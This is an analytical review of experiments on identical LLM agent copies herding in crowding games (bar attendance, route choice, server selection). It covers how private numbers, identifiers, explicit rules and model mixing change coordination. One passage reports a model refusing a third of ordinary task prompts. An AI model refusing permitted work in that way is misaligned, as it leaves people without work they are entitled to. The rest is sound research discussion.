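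| Agents warned, out of 50 | Median travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5 |
| 6 | 67.0 |
| 12 | 63.5 |
| 19 | 64.6 |
| 25 | 67.3 |
| 31 | 71.7 |
| 38 | 78.4 |
| 44 | 87.3 |
| 50 | 94.8 |

Warning 12 agents removed about two thirds of the excess over 60 minutes. Warning 31 had no benefit, and when more than 31 were warned, the mixed crowd did worse than a crowd with no warnings.

Averaging mostly explains this. Agents who saw travel times took the previously emptier road about 70% of the time, which is too often, and warned agents took it about 4% of the time. If each group keeps its habits, the overall share taking that road reaches one half when 30% of the agents, or 15 out of 50, receive the warning. Diversity helped because the two groups erred in opposite directions and the mix happened to be about right. A 50/50 division seems the most diverse, but it did worse than a division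 of 12 and 38.

The best mix took 63.5 minutes, only about a minute less than a crowd in which everyone received the bare tip. Fifty agents choosing independently with the same average would have needed 61.0 minutes. The mix was probably slower because copies within each group still moved together, as they do when everyone gets one broadcast, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect the groups had on each other. Two policies add only limited variety, much as two thresholds would in a fleet.

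### Who pays when people share the road

People can offset the herding of copies, and they profit from doing so. In 24 further rooms of 20 players, Ezaki and colleagues mixed people with 5, 10 or 15 GPT-5.4 mini agents. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents among 20 drivers | People's average time | Agents' average time | Room average |
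|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. When 15 of the 20 drivers were agents, people chose it 91% of the time. This was close to the best balance they could achieve, since 15 agents on one road leave at most five drivers for the other. People did this without a clear idea of how many drivers were agents. When a quarter were, people guessed 63% on average.

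In the rooms with ten agents, the agents' commutes were nine minutes longer than the people's, though the overall average of 61.9 minutes looks like a success. Across all 24 rooms, more than half of the people averaged under an hour, but none of the agents did. These commutes were part of a game, but if clients bear the consequences of their agents' choices, a herding model's clients would lose out and everyone else would gain from their losses, which an observer who looked only at the overall result could miss.

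### Rewarding copies for being different

The commuters had no explicit instruction to differ from each other. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models with and without one. They asked for open-ended answers, such as the name of a city or a colour, under three instructions: give any valid answer, give the same answer as another player, or give a different one. They asked each model every question 50 times and put the same questions to 301 people. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

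| Players | Any answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies responded to the incentive, agreeing less than half as often when agreement meant losing the reward. But they still agreed 27% of the time, about as often as two players would if they picked evenly at random from a list of fewer than four cities, even though there were a great many to choose from. Agreement varied widely by model. DeepSeek-R1 copies agreed 11% of the time and Gemma 3 27B copies 93% of the time. On average, copies of reasoning models gave different answers more often than copies of other models.

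The models' written reasoning usually contained the right idea, to choose something obscure. But copies following this idea tend to choose the same obscure answer.

Ballestero and colleagues then looked for why the copies had trouble choosing different answers. The models could list plenty of answers, so a shortage of them wasn't the cause. When told to write out up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. Setting the temperature as high as each model allowed lowered agreement, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people still did better. Telling the models that they faced an exact copy had little effect on average, though it helped those that didn't reason. Giving the models personas based on the human participants brought their results closer to people's, but didn't match them.

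These questions have many possible answers, so avoiding a match is much easier than in a bar or on two roads. With only two options, two agents choosing independently and with equal odds would still match half the time. The experiment therefore shows how strongly copies resemble each other, but not how large the swings in a crowd would be.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, studied a setting closer to the crowding games. They told 13 models only that the other players ran the same model, and had each copy state its probability of taking each action. They scored the result from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the Nash equilibrium. In two-player games that reward different choices, several open-weight models scored below −0.5. Because the scores were based on stated probabilities rather than sampled actions, these models must have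 chosen a bad mix, whereas Foster's failed to carry out a good one.

Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. But the experiment labeled the two copies Player 1 and Player 2, and a capable model may be able to use those labels to decide who does what. Both models were too expensive to include in the team games. In one of those games, a two-action congestion game, eight of the 11 open-weight models scored below equilibrium, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and a small Gemma 4 model scored about 0.5.

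Giving the copies different labels doesn't always help them coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of one model to collect eight balls within ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one copy reached for it. At temperature zero they never finished, even when the prompt called one Leader and the other Follower. After each collision, both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Asking each copy to predict what the other would do helped, but in this task the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. The copies succeeded far more reliably when the prompt told them to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matched their label.

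A higher temperature separated the two copies on some steps. Yuan and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can go. If N agents draw independently from one distribution over K targets, the probability that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If two agents each pick one of eight balls independently and perfectly at random, the chance that they pick different balls is 7/8. For ten agents and ten targets, the chance that they all pick different targets is less than one in 2,500. For the same reason, if 100 people each decide independently at random whether to go to a bar, exactly 60 won't turn up every night. Deterministic rules can do even worse. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which agents on a ring try to avoid their neighbours' colours, leaves out deterministic greedy methods because they provably fail there.

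### When copies have memories and talk

The main opposing evidence comes from a version of the El Farol problem. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The temperature was 0.7, as in the commuting game, and the prompt set no goal. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay, send a short message to agents nearby, and write a short memory for its next prompt. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only the agents inside were told.

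The copies did not all move together. Attendance rose to the threshold and, in all ten runs, tended to settle slightly above it. In the runs that Takata and colleagues describe in most detail, some agents never went in, and one repeatedly left to make room for others. When the bar became crowded, the share of "stay" actions among agents inside fell from 77% to 42%. Agents who had been inside longer were less likely to leave, so the length of a visit worked somewhat like a personal threshold created by experience.

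This shows that agents with identical weights can behave differently, but it isn't strong evidence that sampling noise was the cause. The agents had different names and starting places, so their prompts differed from the first step. They also reached the bar at different times and could react to crowding, whereas the commuters all had to choose at the same time. No run removed the memories, the messages or the different starting points, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Chance draws may have helped the agents diverge, and memory may then have preserved the differences. That would fit Whitehead's result that learners with identical preferences can sort themselves into regulars and people who stay at home.

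Talking also led the agents to gather in groups before going in, and later to spread hashtags such as "#collaboration" to one another. Departures from the bar dropped at about the time a hashtag first appeared, and stayed low for a while. This looks like herding by imitation, and it may partly explain why the bar stayed a little too full. When the researchers changed the word "bar" to "library", the agents no longer gathered first and mostly went in alone.

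All the agents in these experiments ran models as the developers supply them. Nobody seems to have published tests of whether fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, could teach copies to randomise their actions in a crowding game. Nor does anyone seem to have tested a fleet of separately fine-tuned versions of one model with lasting differences in their thresholds, although such versions would no longer share exactly the same weights.

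## Giving identical copies different inputs

Copies of a model that read the same prompt have the same action probabilities, and raising the temperature does little to change that. It is easier to change the prompt. An operator can give each copy a different number in its prompt, and if the copies act on their numbers, they behave as if they had different thresholds. Two sets of experiments from autumn 2026 tested this with off-the-shelf models. Private numbers helped a good deal in some models and did nothing in others, while giving a whole group the same number often made things worse.

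### One rule, many numbers

Suppose a bar has room for 60 of 100 copies. An operator gives each copy a number between 0 and 1, and every copy goes if its number is below 0.6. How many go depends on how the operator assigns the numbers.

| How copies get their numbers | Standard deviation of attendance from week to week | Who goes |
|---|---|---|
| one random number for everyone, new each week | 49 | everybody or nobody |
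| a separate random number each, new each week | 4.9 | a changing group of about 60 |
| a separate random number each, kept for good | 0 | always the same group of about 60 |
| evenly spaced numbers, reshuffled each week | 0 | a changing group of exactly 60 |

The weights, instructions and rule are the same in every row. In the last row, the operator shuffles the numbers 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995 each night and gives one to each copy. This avoids the random variation in attendance that fresh noise causes. It also avoids the unfairness of fixed differences, because each copy goes on 60% of nights.

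The rule can also respond to a forecast. As before, let R(x) be the share of copies that should go when the forecast is x, and let each copy go if its number u is below R(x). If R is the response curve for thresholds spread over a width w around 0.6, a copy with number u goes whenever the forecast is below

t = 0.6 + w(1/2 − u)

With w = 0.4, a copy whose private number is 0.25 goes if it expects fewer than 70 people, and a copy whose number is 0.75 goes if it expects fewer than 50. Each private number therefore sets a threshold, and the earlier stability conditions apply unchanged. The simpler rule, with a constant 0.6, ignores the forecast, so it can't cause swings, but someone has to know the bar's capacity and update the rule when it changes.

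Computer scientists call the underlying problem symmetry breaking. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, Combes and Yang, 2026) gives the example of copies of one AI model started from the same prompt. A random value shared by all the copies becomes useful once they have distinct labels. If the copies are labelled 1 to 100, each can use the same public random number to shuffle the same list, then look up its own place in it. This would produce the last row of the table without a dealer.

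Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained small neural networks to use random numbers that each agent drew for itself. In their simplest game, two players with the same policy win only if they choose different actions. Each player saw both numbers, so the pair could rank themselves, and they won every time. Deterministic methods won about half the time. In a combat test based on the game StarCraft, agents given unstructured noise instead of the ranking won no battles.

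### Four agents and an identifier

Stock language models have no such training, but some use a number without being asked to. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave models a one-off attendance problem. Each agent chose whether to participate, without seeing the others' choices or communicating with them. The prompt asked the group to minimise the expected value of

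(f − q)²

where f is the share of agents that participate and q is a target, 1/3 in the group tests. It didn't ask for random choices or give the size of the group. It included an irrelevant subject line and, in most conditions, a line that identified the agent, usually with a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits called "agent_id".

The researchers first tested single agents on 64 identifiers. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models tended to treat the identifier as a number and participate if it was in the lowest fraction q of its range. With q = 1/3, an agent following this rule participates if its identifier begins with 38, about 22% of the way up the range, but not if it begins with b4, about 71% of the way up. GPT-5.4 mini was more likely to participate if the identifier was divisible by 1/q, and GPT-6 Luna mixed the two rules. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude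 Sonnet 5 followed neither rule. The models that used thresholds used them much less when the target was one half.

Ezaki and colleagues then formed groups of four agents, with 64 groups for each model and condition. Each cell in the table gives the share of agents that participated, the average loss, and the share of groups in which all four made the same choice.

| Identifying line | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
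|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24% / 0.067 / 39% | 0% / 0.111 / 100% | 11% / 0.076 / 64% |
| private identifier | 36% / 0.041 / 13% | 30% / 0.047 / 20% | 36% / 0.051 / 14% |
| private random number | 33% / 0.051 / 20% | 33% / 0.051 / 20% | 33% / 0.051 / 20% |
| counter from 1 to 4 | 57% / 0.075 / 0% | 22% / 0.043 / 31% | 44% / 0.062 / 9% |
| one shared identifier | 36% / 0.211 / 91% | 32% / 0.192 / 88% | 36% / 0.092 / 33% |
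| identifiers with a common timestamp | 95% / 0.385 / 78% | 93% / 0.368 / 73% | 42% / 0.060 / 11% |

Four agents who each participate independently with probability 1/3 have an average loss of 1/18, or 0.056, and all make the same choice 21% of the time. If all four always make the same choice, and participate a third of the time, the average loss is 2/9, or 0.222.

With private identifiers or private random numbers, losses were between 0.041 and 0.051. These were slightly better than the independent-choice benchmark, probably because of which identifiers happened to come up. The three columns match in the random-number row because, in all 768 answers, the models participated exactly when the number was below 1/3.

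When copies shared one identifier, the participation rate stayed about the same, but 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's became unanimous. Their losses were more than three times the benchmark and higher than the 0.111 loss if nobody had ever participated. GPT-6 Luna answered a given identifier less consistently, so sharing one did less damage.

Although the identifiers with a common timestamp were all different, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini participated more than 90% of the time. Identifiers in this format begin with their creation time, so all those created in September 2026 fall in the lowest 1% of the range, well below 1/3. To check that the date was responsible, the researchers showed single agents identifiers dated 2016, 2026 and 2036, with targets between 1/220 and 1/120. GPT-6 Sol participated in 95% of cases where the date put the identifier below the target and in 0.5% of the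 others. Gemini followed the same pattern more weakly.

Counters made the agents behave differently but did not divide the roles well. GPT-6 Sol's agent 1 participated in 92% of groups, agent 2 in 2%, agent 3 in 100% and agent 4 in 34%. On average, more than two agents participated, while the target was 1.33.

Without an identifier, Gemini never participated. In an earlier trial, summaries of its reasoning often included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would choose alike, so it was better for all to stay out than for all to participate. That conclusion is sensible for a copy that can't randomise and has nothing to distinguish it from the others.

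### Wrong averages, scatter and correlation

The shared identifier and the common timestamp both raised the loss, but for different reasons. For n agents, let pᵢ be agent i's probability of participating and p̄ their average probability. Ezaki and colleagues divided the average loss into three parts, given here for GPT-6 Sol with rounded figures. The correlation term sums over all pairs of agents.

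| Part of the loss | Formula | Private identifiers | Shared identifier | Common timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong average | (p̄ − q)² | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.375 |
| scatter | Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n² | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| correlation | 2ΣCov(i, j)/n² | −0.016 | 0.153 | −0.002 |
| total | | 0.041 | 0.211 | 0.385 |

A wrong average is the easiest fault to find, because the operator only has to compare the participation rate with the target. Testing single agents is enough if the tests use the kind of input the fleet will receive. Tests with random identifiers would not have revealed the timestamp problem.

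Participation rates don't show whether agents' choices are correlated. A 36% rate can look fine even if all four agents always make the same choice. Correlation can be detected by counting unanimous groups, or measuring the variance in the number of participants, and comparing the result with that expected from independent agents with the same participation rate. It can also be detected by sending the same prompt twice. In the single-agent tests, models that used thresholds gave the same answer both times in 78% to 92% of cases, whereas independent draws would have agreed about half the time.

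Scatter is the sampling term from the earlier variance formula, so the operator can calculate it from the agents' participation rates. Separate inputs alone don't remove it. Assigning exactly one of the four agents to participate would reduce the loss from 0.056 to 0.007.

Telling every agent to participate less often would have helped the groups with a common timestamp but not those with a shared identifier, whose average participation was already about right.

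### Labels, instructions and other models

The name of the field affected how much the agents used it, much as prompt layout did in Ezaki and colleagues' earlier experiment with agents on a circle. Sharing an identifier did less harm when the October study called it "record_id", which suggests a document rather than an agent. Sharing it still raised GPT-6 Sol's loss from 0.055 to 0.149, while Gemini mostly stopped participating. When agents received both their own agent_id and a shared record_id, they mainly used the agent_id, and the loss stayed close to its level with private identifiers alone. Copies that work on the same order or support ticket may therefore herd less if each also has its own identifier.

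Telling agents to randomise only partly helped. Ezaki and colleagues instructed them to participate "with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the other agents". With this instruction, sharing an identifier added 0.12 to GPT-6 Sol's loss and 0.06 to Gemini's, compared with 0.17 for each model without it. But 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. If agents had acted independently at the same participation rates, the expected figures would have been 18% and 40%. Without any identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated 3% of the time and Gemini never did, despite the instruction to participate with probability 1/3.

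Irrelevant text can also act as a shared input. In an earlier test with Japanese prompts and no identifiers, reasoning reduced GPT-6 Sol's group loss more when the four agents saw different subject lines than when they all saw the same one. The model's choices were related to features such as whether the length of the subject line was divisible by three. The researchers found these features after collecting the data, and the pattern largely disappeared with English, German or Korean subject lines, so an operator couldn't rely on it to make copies choose differently.

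Models from different developers can also use the same rule. For targets between 1/5 and 1/3, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which used different rules, agreed in 60% of cases. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test groups that mixed models. Still, it suggests that agents built on different companies' models could act together if they read the same order number.

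### Nine jobs and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested agents without the common goal and target share that the prompt supplied in the group task. Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B, or wait. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down.

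The researchers scripted the early rounds so that nine agents remained, each with one last chance to submit its job. Server A could now process six jobs and server B two. The prompt explained that A might recover and would then stay up, and in the main condition it included a record of a job that A had just completed. All nine agents received the same prompt, which didn't mention how many of them were left. If m agents choose A and b choose B, then

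jobs completed = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine choose A, they complete six jobs. If someone assigns seven to A and two to B, they complete eight. If they choose independently with the same probability, their average is highest, at 7.40, when each chooses A 74% of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each chooses A 81% of the time and the average is 7.29. Crowding does less harm here than at the bar, because a full server rejects only the excess jobs.

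The table gives the average number of jobs completed in 24 groups per condition.

| Model | No success record | Record shown | Record and a private number | Chose A when shown only the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 | 98% |
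| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 | 32% |

The record was accurate, and it nearly tripled the number of jobs GPT-6.1 Sol completed. But it also led almost all copies of four of the models to choose A, while Gemini sent most of its jobs to the smaller server. When every agent in a group chose A, each had a two in three chance of finishing its job, but an agent that switched alone to B would have been certain to finish. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both used reasoning, and it didn't prevent this. Opus refused a third of the prompts that contained a number, and the researchers counted each refusal as waiting, so its 5.71 is weak evidence of how it would divide the work.

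Telling agents that nine of them remained didn't solve the problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 still always chose A. GPT-6 Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report (92%, up from 71%) and less often with another (80%, down from 100%).

Ezaki and colleagues also tested whether anything besides the shared prompt linked the copies' choices. For each condition, they estimated the probability of each action from 11 groups, assumed that agents chose independently, and predicted how many jobs a twelfth group would complete. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by only 0.056 jobs. The copies evidently chose independently using the same lopsided probabilities, so for any one prompt the problem was the probabilities themselves.

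### The same numbers, grouped differently

A private number might have helped GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini because it differed between agents, or just because the prompt contained a number. To find out which, Ezaki and colleagues drew 24 random numbers and assigned them to groups of nine agents. The agents in a group all saw the same number in one condition and nine different numbers in the other. Each number went to nine agents in each condition, so both conditions used the same full set of prompts. The agents weren't told what the number was for or whether others had the same one.

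| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol chose A 74% of the time with common numbers and 73% with different ones, which is almost exactly the best rate for independent agents. The difference of two jobs came entirely from correlation. With a common number, 17 of its 24 groups sent every job to A, and the other seven sent most jobs to B and completed only two to four. With different numbers, nine groups completed all eight jobs. Gemini's rates were also similar, at 66% and 67%, but 13 of its groups completed all eight jobs with different numbers, compared with one group with a common number.

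This is the best evidence so far that differences in input can make copies choose differently. The agents as a whole saw the same set of prompts in both conditions and chose A at nearly the same rate, so a change in average behavior can't explain the result.

GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have used the number somewhat like a threshold. In a separate run it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. The cutoff wasn't exact, since some agents with numbers above 0.99 still chose A.

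Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers. GPT-6 Luna chose B only four times in 216 decisions, too few to establish an effect. A different input helps only if it changes what a copy is likely to do. Yuan and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for two agents that each choose one of eight targets and need to choose different ones:

chance of choosing different targets ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/8

Here δ is the distance between the agents' probabilities of choosing each target. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if there is no target that both agents might choose. If the agents ignore their inputs, δ is 0 and the limit is the same 7/8 as for random picks. They can be certain to choose different targets only if δ is 1.

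### A rule for using the number

A model that ignores a random number may still use it if told how. In another test, every agent had a private random number and was told that nine agents remained. A partial rule told agents with numbers below 0.22, or about two in nine, to choose B, and left the others to decide for themselves. A full rule also told the others to choose A.

| Model | No rule | Partial rule | Full rule |
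|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.38 | 7.46 | 7.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.12 | 7.67 | 7.42 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the full rule in every decision, and GPT-6 Luna followed it in 214 of 216 decisions. Haiku had never responded to a number without a rule, but it did as well as Sol once it had one.

The partial rule was less dependable. In an earlier test where agents didn't know how many remained, it raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the Luna agents that were free to decide also chose B. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that rules helped only where they fixed every agent's choice. Haiku's gains under the partial rule suggest this conclusion is too strong, but an operator who can't test the model first would be safer with the full rule.

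Even perfect obedience gave an average of 7.46 jobs instead of eight, because the number of agents who drew a number below 0.22 varied from group to group. With fresh random numbers, the long-run average would be 7.37. Giving the agents evenly spaced numbers would remove this variation. If the nine numbers are 1/18, 3/18, 5/18 and so on up to 17/18, exactly two are below 0.22, so two agents go to B, seven go to A, and the group completes eight jobs every time. The experiment didn't include this, though the obedience of Sol and Haiku suggests that it would work.

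An operator who knows the servers' capacities and exactly how many copies are waiting could assign each job directly, without giving the copies random private numbers. The numbers are more useful when the operator knows roughly what share should go to each server but not how many copies are waiting.

### When crowding costs nothing

Unanimity isn't always wasteful. If n jobs are waiting, the servers can process a and b jobs per round, and h rounds remain, the number of jobs lost when everyone keeps choosing A is

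min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round left, the loss is two. The loss is zero if only six jobs are waiting, because A can process them all, or if two rounds are left, because A can process six jobs in one round and the other three in the next. Ezaki and colleagues tested both zero-loss cases, and every Haiku and Luna group that saw the success record finished all its jobs.

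Crowding can delay jobs even when all of them eventually get done. In a version without a server failure, 16 GPT-6 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose server A, the ten it rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting then all went back to A. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

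Crowding reduces the number of jobs completed when the popular server is small and time is short. With A's capacity cut to three and one round left, the two servers could process five of the nine jobs. GPT-6 Luna's groups completed 4.71 on average without the success record and 3.75 with it, because the record raised the share choosing A from 36% to 91%.

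## Mixing different models and personalities

Instead of giving copies different inputs, an operator could create policy diversity by using models from several developers, giving each agent its own personality, or letting the agents learn separately. The main tests of whether this reduces overload (demand above capacity) come from the physicist Neil Johnson, who also helped develop crowd-anticrowd theory. Mixing reduced overload in some tests and increased it in others, and much of the difference came from how often the agents acted on average.

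### Seven small models

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource, such as charging points for electric cars, with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one GPT-2 model used twice. The largest has 410 million parameters, far fewer than a current chatbot. Johnson chose small models because a car or drone could run one without an internet connection.

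In each round, a model reads recent demand as a list of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. Code outside the model adds up the probabilities of all the digits that are within capacity. This total, P, is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will fit. Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it requests the resource with probability

p·P + (1 − p)(1 − P)

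If P is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 follows its model and goes with probability 0.8. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite and goes with probability 0.2, and an agent with p = 0.5 goes with probability 0.5 whatever the forecast. Agents in the evolutionary minority game described earlier had the same kind of number. Johnson's agents started with dispositions evenly spaced from 0 to 1. They gained a point for going when demand was within capacity or holding back when it wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

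Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Dispositions change through learning | Agents form groups | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical | no | no | calculation |
| 2 | identical | yes | no | calculation |
| 3 | different | no | no | experiment |
| 4 | different | yes | no | experiment |
| 5 | different | yes | yes | experiment |

At level 5, agents join others with similar dispositions and leave groups that do badly. At levels 1 and 3, dispositions have no effect because every p is fixed at 1. Johnson ran each experiment 20 times at each capacity, with 500 rounds per run.

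When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. Diverse models that learned did worse than level 1. With room for four or more of the seven agents, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload. The switch came at a capacity-to-population ratio of about 0.5, and at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

### What opposed groups do

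At level 5, the seven agents usually split within about 50 rounds into two opposed groups of three and one lone agent. Johnson uses this split to explain why forming groups reduced overload when the resource was scarce. As in crowd-anticrowd theory, n agents that always move together contribute n² to the variance. Seven agents in one herd therefore give 7² = 49, while the three groups give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19.

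The figure of 19 assumes that the groups act independently. If the two groups of three always do the opposite of each other, they cancel out, leaving only the single agent's variance of 1. Seven agents that each flip their own coin have a total variance of 7, so groups that don't always do the opposite of each other can still have a higher variance than agents with no groups.

Overload also depends on average demand, which the disposition formula affects. If dispositions average one half and all the models make the same forecast, expected demand is half the population whatever the value of P, because followers' higher chance of going is offset by opponents' lower chance. Johnson's models made different forecasts and their dispositions changed, so this is only approximate. But Johnson reports that average demand stayed at around three or four of the seven agents even when there was room for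 more.

The table gives the overload rates that coin flipping would produce. In the last two columns, each group of three shares one coin flip.

| Capacity | Each agent goes with probability capacity/7 | Each agent tosses a fair coin | Groups of 3, 3 and 1 toss separately | The two groups of 3 always do opposite things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 75% | 100% |
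| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 13% | 0% |

Fair coins reproduce Johnson's crossover without any models, learning or groups. They do worse than the calibrated coins in the second column up to a capacity of three and better from four up. At a capacity of one, Johnson's level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins. Most of the crossover may therefore come from comparing a population that aims at capacity with one that sends about half its members regardless of capacity.

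The table also casts doubt on Johnson's account of why groups helped. With 15 agents, forming groups lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six, but raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for ten. If average demand is above capacity, steadier demand makes overload more frequent, because demand seldom drops low enough to fit. Both results would make sense if the groups made demand swing more widely around an average of about half the population, since demand would then fall to six or below more often and also rise above ten more often.

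Some agents did well even when the system as a whole was failing. At a capacity of one, the followers at level 5 won 84% of the time. But only agents that hold back can win in an overloaded round, so the followers won by staying away in at least three quarters of all rounds, and rarely by getting the resource.

### No run of identical models

Level 1 is labelled as identical models, but Johnson never ran seven copies of one model. The calculation has each agent independently choose "go" with probability capacity/7. It therefore assumes that the copies ignore recent demand and don't have to learn how often to go.

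Real copies may do none of this. Seven copies of GPT-2 reading the same digits would all compute the same P, so their chances of going would rise and fall together. Their average demand would depend on how well GPT-2 predicts digits, and nothing would keep it at capacity. Ezaki and colleagues note that agents with the same input can at best match well-chosen independent randomisation, so level 1 is close to the best such copies can do and is a poor guide to what they usually do.

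Level 2 doesn't supply the missing run of identical models, because Johnson calculated that level too, and it adds learning. A full set of the experiments took about 90 minutes on one graphics chip, so a run of identical models would need little computing time.

This affects Johnson's practical advice that, in his example, a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap firmware, while a city with five stations should invest in diverse models and learning. Identical firmware is a good choice for two stations if each car draws its own random number and goes with probability 2/7. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same of seven copies of a language model that read the same data feed. With five stations, fair coins would cut overload from 36% to 6% of rounds, but any population can reduce overload by making fewer requests, and fair coins would leave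 an average of 1.6 stations unrequested, compared with 0.5 for the calibrated coins.

The experiment is better evidence about dispositions than about models. The three GPT-2 agents ended up in one group and the two Pythia agents in the other, but Johnson had given the GPT-2 agents the highest starting dispositions and the Pythia agents the lowest. The smaller OPT model started at 0.33 and joined the Pythia agents, while the larger OPT model started at 0.50 and stayed on its own. If an agent's disposition, a single lasting number, mostly determines its group, copies of one model with different dispositions might form similar groups. That would help an operator with only one model, but it is untested.

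### Chatbots with personalities

In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, larger models played a similar game in groups of three or four, over 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. Each prompt gave the number of players, the capacity, recent attendance and the scoring rule, which was the same as Johnson's. Most agents also received a personality. An optimist, for example, was told "You expect the bar won't be too crowded". All the prompts gave the same attendance threshold of 0.5 as optional guidance, regardless of personality.

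With four agents and room for two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had gone to the bar with probability one half, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

The runs can't establish that more capable models herd more, because personalities and methods of adding randomness also varied between runs. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences could explain part of the gap in herding, and they give no confidence intervals for the comparison.

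The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into three types by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents in the four-player runs with large models belonged to the type they call aggressive. Aggressive agents went to an overloaded bar in 21% of rounds on average. With room for two, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so a 72.5% rate means that the average agent was in an overloaded bar at least 54% of the time. Nineteen agents like that would have raised the average for the whole type above 21%. Perhaps the two figures come from different runs.

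The coin flips are also a demanding standard, because the prompt told agents to maximise their own score, and staying at home when there was room lost them a point. If all four agents randomise with the same probability, and none could gain by changing its own, each goes about 65% of the time and the bar is overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to this, so it isn't evidence of herding and may just reflect agents trying to maximise their scores.

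Correlation that would matter in a large fleet can also be hard to detect in a small group. By Mori and Johnson's formula, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of agents raises the variance of attendance by only 3% with four agents, but multiplies it by 11 with 1,000.

#### One personality for everyone

In another set of runs, three agents with the same personality competed for one place. All of them ran the larger models, but Mori and Johnson don't make clear whether the three agents in a group ran the same model or three different ones.

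| Agents | Overload | Effective diversity (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|
| all risk-averse | 25% | 2.95 |
| all contrarian | 70% | 2.88 |
| all trend-followers | 81% | 2.95 |
| all optimists | 89% | 2.98 |
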